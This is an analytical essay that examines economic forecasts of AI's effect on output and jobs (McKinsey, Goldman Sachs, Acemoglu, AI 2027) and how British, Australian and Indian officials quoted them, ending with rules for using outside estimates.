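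McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) builds its estimate from 63 uses, such as drafting marketing emails or writing code, across 16 business functions. For each use, it estimates the savings or extra revenue that companies could gain. The total assumes full adoption of the AI available in 2023 and is not tied to a date, so if the benefits fall short in 2030, McKinsey can reply that companies have not finished adopting.

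Fixing adoption at its maximum also makes the range look precise. The high figure is only 1.7 times the low one because adoption, the input that had made MGI's Internet of Things estimates inaccurate, does not vary. Elsewhere in the same report, McKinsey let adoption vary and estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth until 2040, a sixfold range. Over 17 years, the total gain would range from less than 2% to about 11%.

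McKinsey also estimated that generative AI would increase the value of all AI by 15% to 40%. It appears to have divided its low estimate for generative AI by its high estimate for other AI, $17.7 trillion, and its high estimate for generative AI by its low estimate for other AI, $11 trillion. Dividing low by low and high by high gives about 24% to 25%. The wider range makes sense only if generative AI could come in at the low end while other AI came in at the high end, or the reverse. *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023), in *Fortune*, gave only the top of McKinsey's dollar range in its headline.

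The report also moved up MGI's estimate of when half of all current work would be automated. The new midpoint was 2045, in a range from 2030 to 2060. McKinsey gave the old midpoint as 2053 and called the change roughly a decade. MGI's original 2017 report had given about 2055, so the estimate moved by eight or ten years, depending on which earlier date is used.

McKinsey explained this revision better than most. In 2017, its experts thought machines might match the typical person's understanding of language in 2027 at the earliest. In 2023, they judged that machines had already done so. Activities that take up a quarter of all working time require this ability, so McKinsey's estimate of the share of working hours that existing technology could automate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 70%.

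The explanation covers only what machines can do. In MGI's model, an earlier capability date automatically produces an earlier adoption date, but McKinsey offered no evidence that firms had become quicker to adopt new technology. The experts' early and late dates for new capabilities also moved closer together, which McKinsey attributed to greater confidence. Yet the same experts' dates for language capabilities had just proved wrong by at least four years, which was a reason for less confidence.

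In November 2025, MGI's *Agents, robots, and us* estimated that existing technology could automate 57% of US working hours. This is below the 2023 figure even though AI had improved greatly, so the difference must come from the method or from covering only the United States. MGI also estimated that, in its middle adoption scenario, AI and robots could produce $2.9 trillion of value a year in the United States by 2030.

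### Goldman Sachs's 7% and 300 million jobs

In March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could do a quarter of the work in the United States and 18% of the work in the world. They used the occupational database from Blinder's study and assumed that generative AI could do 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-level scale of difficulty (for example, working out the interest cost of financing a new building). They excluded jobs done mainly outdoors or by physical labour.

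Goldman's 300 million is an estimate of how much work is exposed to AI, expressed as full-time jobs. Goldman expected AI to replace only about 7% of US workers and to help another 63% do their jobs. The BBC nevertheless reported in a headline that AI could "replace" the equivalent of 300 million jobs.

Both headline figures are about half of what Goldman's intermediate results seem to imply. The world has roughly 3.4 billion workers, and 18% of them is about 600 million. Goldman also estimated that AI could add 1.4 percentage points a year to world productivity growth for ten years, which compounds to about 15%, but its output estimate was 7%. Hatzius and colleagues may have counted fewer countries or assumed that poorer ones would adopt AI later, but they did not show either step.

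For the United States, Goldman's central estimate was that AI would raise annual growth in output per worker by 1.5 percentage points. Most of this came from workers who kept their jobs, since the gain was still 1.2 points if AI displaced nobody. Goldman based this gain on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where output per worker grew two to three points a year faster. Firms that adopt early are likely to be those with the most to gain, and Bivens made the same objection to MGI's offshoring study.

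Goldman's range of 0.3 to 3.0 points comes from changing one assumption at a time. Much weaker AI reduces the boost to 0.3 points, and spreading adoption over 30 years instead of ten cuts any boost to a third. If both happened, the boost would be about 0.1 points, well below the published range.

| Estimate | What the range varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, $11.2–15.7 trillion in 2030 | Speed and timing of adoption, value of product quality | Link between technology and productivity, ease of starting new firms |
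| McKinsey, $2.6–4.4 trillion a year | Benefit from each use | Full adoption, AI's abilities in 2023 |
| Goldman Sachs, 0.3–3.0 points of US productivity growth a year | AI's abilities, displacement and adoption time, one at a time | The other two inputs in each test |

Goldman Sachs told clients that the estimate was too uncertain to include in its main economic forecasts. It later published a forecast with specific dates, written by Briggs and Kodnani, who had also written the 2023 report. Goldman expected AI to start having a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth by 2034, about a quarter of the boost Briggs and Kodnani had thought possible once adoption was widespread.

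Goldman earns fees from companies that raise money for AI, and it discloses that its analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits. But in a 2024 issue of its research magazine, it published Briggs's views alongside the sceptical views of Daron Acemoglu and Jim Covello, Goldman's own head of stock research.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, calculated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including machines and labour) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A Marginal Revolution blog post on an earlier draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stressed that the gain was for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. The blogger thought a boost ten times as large was plausible.

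The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu used earlier studies' estimates that AI could do or assist with 19.9% of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI had reduced the labour cost of a task by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

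Goldman's result can be written in the same form. In the 2024 issue, Briggs estimated that AI would eventually automate 25% of tasks and raise US labour productivity by 9% over ten years, which implies a labour saving of 36% on each automated task. The table shows both gains in terms of labour productivity so that they can be compared.

| Calculation | Tasks AI could do | Share of those for which firms use AI | Labour saved on each | Gain over ten years |
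|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Acemoglu, if firms used AI for every exposed task | 19.9% | 100% | 27% | 5.4% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2024 | 25% | 100% | 36% | 9% |

Goldman's estimated gain is about seven times Acemoglu's. Goldman assumes higher exposure and a higher saving, each of which accounts for a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of more than four comes from Acemoglu's assumption that firms will find AI worth using for only 23% of the tasks it could do. Since the two sides nearly agree about what AI can do, most of the gap comes from how much of it they expect firms to adopt within a decade.

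The 23% is open to challenge because it comes from a study of computer vision, such as cameras that inspect products. A vision system often needs costly adaptation to each workplace, whereas a company can use one language model for many tasks. Briggs replied to Acemoglu that AI's cost would fall, as it does for most new technologies, and that displaced workers would produce something else. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

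Acemoglu's reply on the size of the saving is that the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He expected smaller savings on harder tasks that depend on context, so in the draft he lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain to less than 0.55%.

Aghion and Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but reached a central estimate of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers and attributes the gap to their different inputs. Acemoglu co-directs the centre, but readers can check the result by redoing the multiplication.

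Acemoglu kept the 0.66% estimate when the paper appeared in a journal in 2025, and he has remained sceptical since. In June 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his view that most of what people read about AI is wrong. In October, in an exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he wrote that there was "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities", but suggested that AI companies might be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He can accept that AI has become far more capable and still defend a low estimate, because most of the gap between his estimate and Goldman's comes from their assumptions about adoption.

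### AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains no range for output or jobs. The AI Futures Project, a small American think tank, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story. In the story, a leading AI company automates its programming early in 2027 and then its research, and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of the year. The story has two alternative endings, one in which humans go extinct and one in which the company slows down in time to prevent this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, previously worked at OpenAI.

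Critics accused the group of advocacy, arguing that a vivid story makes one future feel more likely than the evidence warrants and that its writers wanted governments to act on it. A physicist who blogs as titotal also criticised the forecasting model behind the story because one of the model's curves produced early dates almost regardless of how capable AI was assumed to be at the start.

The AI Futures Project tries to influence policy. In 2026 it published proposals for US regulation and a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. On 10 November it released both new forecasts and a proposal for AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power.

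Its members replied that they had never been confident about 2027. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises their January 2026 post, which corrected press reports on this point. Kokotajlo's median date at publication was 2028, so he gave less than even odds that the story's main events would happen on time. The title made the misunderstanding likely, much as Blinder's articles had encouraged people to read his exposure estimate as a forecast. Astral Codex Ten, a co-author's blog, links to a post that collects objections to the scenario and the team's responses.

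A better defence is that the group publishes dates, probabilities and revisions, which PwC, McKinsey and Goldman mostly do not. It has revised its forecasts both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had pushed his median date for an "automated coder" back to late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. In August, the group reported slightly shorter timelines and a change of method.

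The largest revision came in November 2026, in the AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update". All its authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

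The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such a forecast can be graded with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 65% scores 0.12 and one who gave it 35% scores 0.42. If it does not happen, the scores are reversed. A fair record would grade every version of the forecast, because otherwise a group that revises several times a year can point to whichever version turned out best.

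Some of the milestones need clearer resolution criteria. The automated coder milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which it would prefer. The November forecast also makes an exception for a deliberate slowdown, so it is partly a scenario. If governments restrict AI in 2027 and the milestone is not reached, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

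### What output and jobs data show by December 2026

None of the large output estimates has reached its target year. PwC's figures implied that world GDP would grow by about 3% a year from 2016 to 2030 without further AI and 4% with it. Actual growth has averaged a little under 3%, below even the path without AI. PwC assumed that nothing else would change and did not foresee a pandemic, so the shortfall does not refute its estimate. Total GDP in 2030 will be a poor test too, because nobody will be able to observe the same world without AI.

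In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence up to about June 2026. They found that AI's effects on productivity and the labour market still appeared small. Productivity growth had picked up, but they thought the causes probably predated generative AI. They also found that adoption was growing rapidly, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

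These findings fit both Acemoglu's estimate and Goldman's forecast, in which AI has no measurable effect before 2027. The two will remain hard to tell apart for several years because US productivity growth often changes by a full percentage point from one year to the next. Swings that large would hide a boost of 0.07 points and could easily hide one of 0.4.

Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That averages about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million US workers who are laid off or dismissed in a typical month. The count for October 2026 was only 1,200 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

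Goldman's count of AI-linked layoffs could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors prefer that explanation to falling sales. Another may replace staff with AI without saying so, or stop hiring. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, noted that Goldman had not shown how it counts. The same article cites a Stanford study that found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. A count of layoffs would mostly leave out losses of this kind.

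Goldman also estimated that data-centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the construction jobs come from building AI's infrastructure rather than using AI, and many will end when the buildings are finished.

Goldman has meanwhile raised its forecast of eventual displacement from 7% of workers in 2023 to about 9%, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in October 2026 in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In the United States, 9% is more than 14 million people, about 70 times the layoffs counted so far. Briggs expected companies to make most of the cuts in a recession, because they had saved automation layoffs for downturns in the past. In November, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expected the current market, with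 little hiring and little firing, to last another year.

The delay is plausible, but it also makes the forecast harder to disprove, since a good year with few layoffs is now consistent with it. The next recession could test it. If Briggs is right, occupations exposed to AI should lose a larger share of their jobs, relative to other occupations, than they did in earlier recessions, and those jobs should not come back afterwards.

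### Capability and adoption

Many forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's performance on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected it to solve about 13% by June 2022, and it solved 50%. MGI's experts also expected progress in language to come later than it did. Four years after Steinhardt's test, AI was also solving problems without known answers. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities has begun.

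Adoption has more often been slower than forecast, as with the Internet of Things. This is not a reliable rule, because with self-driving cars the technology was late as well.

A forecast that combines capability and adoption can look accurate even if both parts are wrong. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 expected AI to master a task in 2027 and firms to take eight years to adopt it, which gives 2035. If AI masters the task in 2023 but firms take 13 years, adoption is complete in 2036. The forecast is off by only one year, even though it put mastery four years too late and allowed five years too few for adoption. Its small overall error is therefore not a good reason to trust the forecaster's next capability date.

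A few AI companies determine most of what the best systems can do, while adoption depends on millions of employers, who have to reorganise work, protect data, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for errors. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a hospital will change its procedures, and slow adoption by hospitals is weak evidence that AI has stopped improving.

This matters especially for *AI 2027*, because its scenario depends very little on ordinary adoption. It depends on a leading AI company using its own systems for research, which such a company has the expertise and motive to do quickly. AI could therefore come close to the scenario's predictions while national productivity figures barely moved. The 208,000 layoffs are almost no evidence about whether this will happen.

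Economists can accept that AI is progressing rapidly and still reject the largest growth forecasts. Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish on AI" but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10% to 15%. Moll and Imas's lower figure is still above the growth that Goldman's central estimate of 2023 would have produced in the United States.

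The past record of slow adoption could become a poor guide if AI takes over the work of installing and adapting software. Researchers could check for this by measuring how long ordinary firms take to put each new generation of AI into regular use. If that delay shrinks with each generation, forecasters will have a reason, independent of benchmark scores, to predict earlier adoption.

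## How governments use these estimates and what AI governance bodies can learn

Governments have quoted estimates of AI's economic value since they began writing national AI strategies. In June 2018 India's planning body, NITI Aayog, cited the consultancy Accenture's estimate that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. NITI Aayog used this single figure to help argue for new research centres and a national marketplace for AI data. Accenture, which sells AI services, had described the gain as potential.

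British and Australian officials have often had a range to work with. They usually gave both ends of it in technical papers but only one figure in press releases.

### Britain's £400 billion

In 2023 Google commissioned the consultancy Public First to estimate what Google's products and AI were worth to Britain. Public First's *Google's Impact* (2023) calculated that AI tools could save the average worker more than 100 hours a year. Google's *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* said that "under the right conditions" AI could create over £400 billion in economic value by 2030. Ebrahimi (2023) pointed out in *Google* that the estimate left out AI's effects on some jobs and businesses.

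The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) repeated the estimate that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. A footnote cited Public First's report, but the text mentioned neither Google nor the conditions. In October 2025 a government agency, Skills England, published a press release headed *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*. It credited the estimate to the Action Plan and quoted Google's director of public policy in support of the agency's work. The *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) of the agency's report did name the Google study.

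The figure was "over £400 billion" from Google, "£400 billion" in the Action Plan and "up to £400 billion" from Skills England. It went from a minimum to a single estimate to a maximum without any new calculation. Skills England's headline also treated AI's entire potential value as the size of a skills gap. Weinstein (2025), writing for Google in *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle*, said that half of the £400 billion depended on workers adopting AI, so even by Google's account training could not deliver all of it. Google also used the figure in its own policy agenda for Britain.

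When the UK government first announced the Action Plan in 2024, it warned that the gains depended on adoption and might come gradually, according to the OECD policy database's entry *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. On the day it published the plan, it quoted the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which had estimated that AI could raise British productivity by 0.9% to 1.5% a year, according to Dorrell's *The IMF says the UK is primed to benefit from AI*. In January 2025 the government wrote that AI could raise productivity by "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year" if the country fully embraced it, worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy* repeated this almost word for word.

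The £47 billion is about 1.5% of British GDP, so it appears to be the amount by which the yearly benefit would grow each year. On that reading, the economy would be about £235 billion a year larger after five years and £470 billion after ten. A reader could easily mistake £47 billion for the whole yearly benefit, which would understate the claim tenfold by the end of the decade.

The IMF did not put these gains in its own forecast. In July 2024 it estimated Britain's long-term potential growth at 1.3% a year and listed AI among the things that might raise that rate, noting "high uncertainty" about the effect. According to the IMF's summary of its later paper, *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), the gains depend on infrastructure, financing, regulation, skills and openness to trade, and Britain has bottlenecks in all five.

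### A British estimate that readers can check

The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (January 2026) starts from an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The OECD's range depends on how fast firms adopt AI and whether developers build software to go with it. The government converted this range into £55 billion to £140 billion of extra output in 2030 and called the result "highly uncertain".

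In the medium scenario, adoption grows at a constant rate from 5% of the economy in 2024 to 47% in 2034, which puts it at 19.2% in 2030. Dividing 19.2 by 47 gives 41%, so the government assumed that Britain would have 41% of the ten-year gain by 2030. The ten-year gain is 10.1%, so the gain by 2030 is 4.1%, or £117 billion on forecast output of £2,840 billion.

The government published its equations, so anyone can test them, and one step looks wrong. Dividing the starting adoption of 5% by 47% gives 11%, so the formula assigns 11% of AI's ten-year gain to 2024, before the ten years have begun. Measuring the gain from 2024 instead lowers all three results.

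| Adoption scenario | Adoption in 2034 | Adoption in 2030 | Gain in 2030, government's formula | Gain in 2030, measured from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 15% | £55 billion | £44 billion |
| Medium | 47% | 19% | £117 billion | £97 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | 22% | £140 billion | £120 billion |

The shape of the adoption curve matters more than this error. If adoption rose linearly in the medium scenario, it would reach 30% in 2030, and the corrected gain would be about £170 billion. That is above the top of the published range because all three scenarios assume most adoption comes late.

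In a press release about the same training programme, the UK government mentioned only "up to £140 billion". Its *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) gave both ends of the range, with a footnote to the method, and announced schemes worth over £200 million to promote adoption. Neither that paper nor the January explainer mentions the earlier figure of £400 billion, which is almost three times the new high figure. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, because "economic value" can include benefits that official output figures leave out.

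BCG has published a rival estimate under a title that refers to a £1 trillion opportunity for Britain. It expects AI to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, less than the OECD expects. Its headline figure of £400 billion to £1 trillion is nevertheless larger than the government's £140 billion, because BCG adds up the gains over a decade while the government's figure is for a single year.

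### Australia's $116 billion

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) is the final report of an inquiry by the Australian government's independent economic adviser. It lists studies in which AI raises total factor productivity by 0.5% to 13% over ten years. The Commission considered a gain above 2.3% "likely".

The Commission reached 2.3% by changing two of Acemoglu's inputs. It kept the assumption that AI could do or assist with about 20% of tasks, but raised the share of those tasks for which firms would use AI from 23% to 70%. The 70% is the average of 50%, for systems that firms build for themselves, and 90%, for ready-made ones such as chatbots. The Commission also assumed that half of all uses would save capital, such as office space, as well as labour. This raised the gain on each affected task from 11.5% to 16.4%. Multiplying 20% by 70% by 16.4%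 gives 2.3%. Dividing that by labour's share of income, 53%, gives a 4.3% rise in labour productivity, worth A$116 billion.

The higher adoption rate triples Acemoglu's result, and the capital savings add about 40% more. The Commission called the gain likely mainly because most other studies had found larger ones. But several of those studies use the same formula as Acemoglu, so their agreement partly reflects similar inputs. Two of them also have ranges that start below 2.3%, at 0.7% and 1.3%.

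The final report also gives a low figure, a 0.5% gain worth A$26 billion. In its August 2025 press release for the interim report, the Productivity Commission omitted the low figure and announced that AI "will likely add more than $116 billion". InnovationAus' *PC wants stay on AI rules to unlock $116bn* also dropped the word "likely". In an earlier submission, the Commission wrote that a robust estimate was difficult to make, then cited an estimate of "up to $115 billion" by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia.

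The Commission used the figure to argue against new regulation. The government had been considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission advised it to pause that work and to write AI-specific rules only as "a last resort", Information Age reported. Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, also relies mainly on existing law.

But A$116 billion is the whole estimated gain from AI, and the Commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the effect of AI reforms. Guardrails would cost only the part of the gain that they prevented. If they reduced adoption by 5%, the loss would be about A$6 billion a year, which the government could weigh against the harm avoided. Guardrails might even increase adoption if they made customers and firms trust AI more. The Human Technology Institute, a research group in Sydney, objected that the interim report stressed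 benefits that depended on "unproven assumptions".

The Commission cited better evidence for its position elsewhere in the report, from studies of the EU's data protection law. One found that the law had halved the number of new apps entering the market. These studies concern a different law, but unlike the A$116 billion estimate, they measure the effects of an actual regulation.

### The cost of the EU's AI Act

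In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, estimated that the proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had helped the European Commission estimate compliance costs, replied that the think tank had applied those costs far too widely. The main requirements covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Reducing the €31 billion in proportion gives €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion.

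The Commission's own range was also open to doubt. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 systems and found that 18% were high-risk and that it was unclear whether another 40% were. Still, the €31 billion estimate was based on the assumption that the law would cover everything it might affect. ITIF had accused Blinder of exaggerating offshoring in a similar way. The EU adopted the Act in 2024.

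The table compares the Indian, British and Australian documents.

| Document | Figure printed | Full range? | Conditions? | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, strategy, 2018 | 1.3 points of growth | No | No | Research centres, data marketplace |
| UK, Action Plan, January 2025 | £400 billion | No | No | Public support for AI adoption |
| UK, press release, January 2025 | Up to 1.5 points a year | Top only | In part | The Action Plan |
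| UK, press release, January 2026 | Up to £140 billion | Top only | In part | Training 10 million workers |
| UK, policy paper, June 2026 | £55–140 billion | Yes | In a footnote | Over £200 million for adoption schemes |
| Australia, press release, August 2025 | More than A$116 billion | No | General caveat | No economy-wide AI rules |
| Australia, final report, December 2025 | A$116 billion, or A$26 billion at the low end | Mostly | Yes | AI-specific rules only as a last resort |

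### How official and scientific bodies express uncertainty

Statistical agencies have to decide how much AI should change their forecasts. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts an occupation's projection only if research gives clear expectations about a technology's effect. Otherwise, the bureau assumes technology will change jobs at about the same pace as before.

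The article gives two past decisions as examples. BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. It did adjust for digital cameras, which were already replacing film, and projected that jobs for photo-processing workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. They fell by 67%, almost three times as much.

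For 2023 to 2033, BLS projects 17.9% more software developers, 1.2% more paralegals and 4.4% fewer insurance claims adjusters. It gives no ranges, but it warns that its methods "are not designed to capture extremely rapid technological change". Someone who expects such change therefore knows not to rely on the projections, but has no official alternative. BLS could provide one by publishing a second set of projections that assumes rapid adoption.

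Climate scientists have tried to make words such as "likely" more precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took these terms to mean chances closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and understood them better when the numbers appeared beside the words. The Australian Productivity Commission did not define "likely", so its readers cannot tell whether it meant a chance of 55% or 95%.

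The IPCC has not always given probabilities. In 2000 it published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more probable. The next year it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that if experts gave no probabilities, readers would make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, and that scientists cannot estimate the probabilities of those choices as they can for natural processes.

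Schneider's worry proved justified. Many later studies used a scenario with very high emissions as "business as usual", which Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised as misleading in 2020. But Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that a forecast is of limited use to a government if it already includes a guess about what that government will do. Forecasters can meet both objections by giving separate probabilities for outcomes under each policy, much as RAND's weapons panel in 1964 gave separate dates for unchanged policy and a crash programme.

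AI governance bodies have mostly preferred scenarios. In 2026 the OECD described four paths to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judged all of them plausible. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, also treats a slowdown and a sharp acceleration as plausible. So many experts may not be able to agree on more than that, but "plausible" can describe a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and a minister might prepare very differently for each.

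The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asks panels for probabilities instead. In 2022 it ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and the experts gave 24.6%. Nobody could measure the forecasters' accuracy this way if they had offered only a set of plausible scenarios. The institute has since started a panel that asks experts about AI every month.

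Specialists surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) also ranked validating forecasts, including ones that have only partly come due, among the highest-priority problems in AI forecasting. Only 15 people took part in the first round and 12 in the second.

### Seven rules for using an outside estimate

A regulator, safety institute or ministry could avoid most of the failures in this record by following seven rules.

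| Rule | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ask for a probability, or label the figure a scenario | MGI gave none for its 400 to 800 million displaced workers |
| Print the full range | MGI left its slowest scenario out of that headline |
| Separate exposure, adoption and outcome | Critics took Blinder's count of offshorable jobs as a forecast of losses |
| Fix resolution criteria and a review date | Forrester never defined what counted as a job lost to offshoring |
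| Require publishers to explain revisions | McKinsey changed its quantum estimate for finance without explanation |
| Disclose commercial interests | A coal-industry group published the estimate of the internet's electricity use |
| Seek a rival estimate | The three best-known automation estimates of the 2010s relied on the same 70 labelled occupations |

Officials who quote a full range should state whether it covers one year or a decade, or a reader will rank BCG's estimate above the OECD's. They should also give the central case if there is one, which may not be the midpoint. The midpoint of the government's range of £55 billion to £140 billion is about £98 billion, but its medium scenario is £117 billion.

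Resolution criteria can't be applied without data. *Assessing the Impact of New Technologies on the Labor Market*, which the polling company Gallup wrote for BLS, concluded that policymakers lack the data they need to understand how technology affects work. A body that wants to judge an estimate in 2030 therefore has to arrange the surveys now. Britain's planned AI Economics Institute could help, since companies have agreed to share data with the government on how AI is changing jobs.

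Disclosing who commissioned an estimate works best in the sentence that gives the number, as in "an estimate commissioned by Google", because a press officer is less likely to drop those words than a footnote. A commercial interest alone is no reason to reject an estimate, since a company that sells AI may also know the most about it.

A rival estimate should come from someone with different assumptions. Public First's *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, produced for Microsoft, put AI's potential at £550 billion by 2035. Agreement between that figure and the £400 billion estimate would be weak evidence, because the same consultancy produced both for companies that sell AI. Comparing Acemoglu's estimate with Goldman Sachs's is more useful because it shows that adoption accounts for most of the gap, so officials can collect evidence on adoption.

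### The rules applied to the Australian figure

The A$116 billion estimate is a good test case because the Commission published every input. The next table keeps the Commission's figures for exposure and for the gain on each task, and changes only the adoption figure.

| Share of suitable tasks for which firms use AI | Source of the share | Productivity gain over ten years | Extra GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
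| 23% | Acemoglu | 0.75% | A$38 billion |
| 50% | Commission, for systems firms build themselves | 1.6% | A$83 billion |
| 70% | Commission's average | 2.3% | A$116 billion |
| 90% | Commission, for ready-made systems | 3.0% | A$149 billion |

This shows that "at least A$116 billion" depends on high adoption, but it is still not a full range, because exposure and the gain on each task are uncertain too. The 70% is an estimate of where AI would be profitable, and actual use could fall well short of that, as it did with the Internet of Things.

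Checking the figure would require a fixed measure of AI use. The Commission cites one survey in which 68% of Australian businesses had adopted AI by March 2023, and another in which 33% of the smallest firms had done so by early 2025. Neither survey measures the share of tasks. The Commission could name in advance a survey that does, and set a review for 2030.

The phrase "over the next decade" also needs correcting because it suggests a ten-year total. A$116 billion is 4.3% of one year's GDP, so it is the yearly gain after ten years. The Commission sells no AI services, and Acemoglu's paper provides the rival estimate.

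A press release could include most of this in three sentences: "If firms use AI for 23% to 90% of the tasks it suits, Australia's GDP could be A$38 billion to A$149 billion a year higher in ten years. We put the chance of a gain above A$116 billion at two in three. We will compare actual use with these assumptions in 2030." Two in three is the IPCC's minimum probability for "likely", and the Commission would have to decide whether it agreed with that estimate.

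### Objections to the rules

A wide range without probabilities may be enough for decisions that have to work in many different futures. The Action Plan argues for public investment in AI on this basis, conceding that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years but judging investing too little riskier than investing too much. This argument doesn't need the £400 billion figure. A larger number adds nothing if the investment would pay off at £55 billion, but if it would pay off only above £300 billion, ministers have to ask how likely a figure that high is.

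Track records also can't settle disputes about rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in each decade and another gives 1%. Even if the first is right, there is a 35% chance that a century will pass without one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups' accuracy on questions resolved by 2025 did not show which to believe. Governance bodies can score forecasts of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as when a model will first pass a test of dangerous skills. For the catastrophe itself, they have to weigh the experts' reasons and the size of the harm, and a 0.38% chance could still justify expensive precautions.

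The record of slow adoption is also no reason to discount warnings about dangerous capabilities. The forecasts of connected factories and self-driving cars depended on millions of customers, whereas one group with access to a capable model might be enough for a serious cyberattack. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated what AI would be able to do, so an official who marked down every AI forecast because consultancies had overestimated adoption would be adjusting capability forecasts in the wrong direction.

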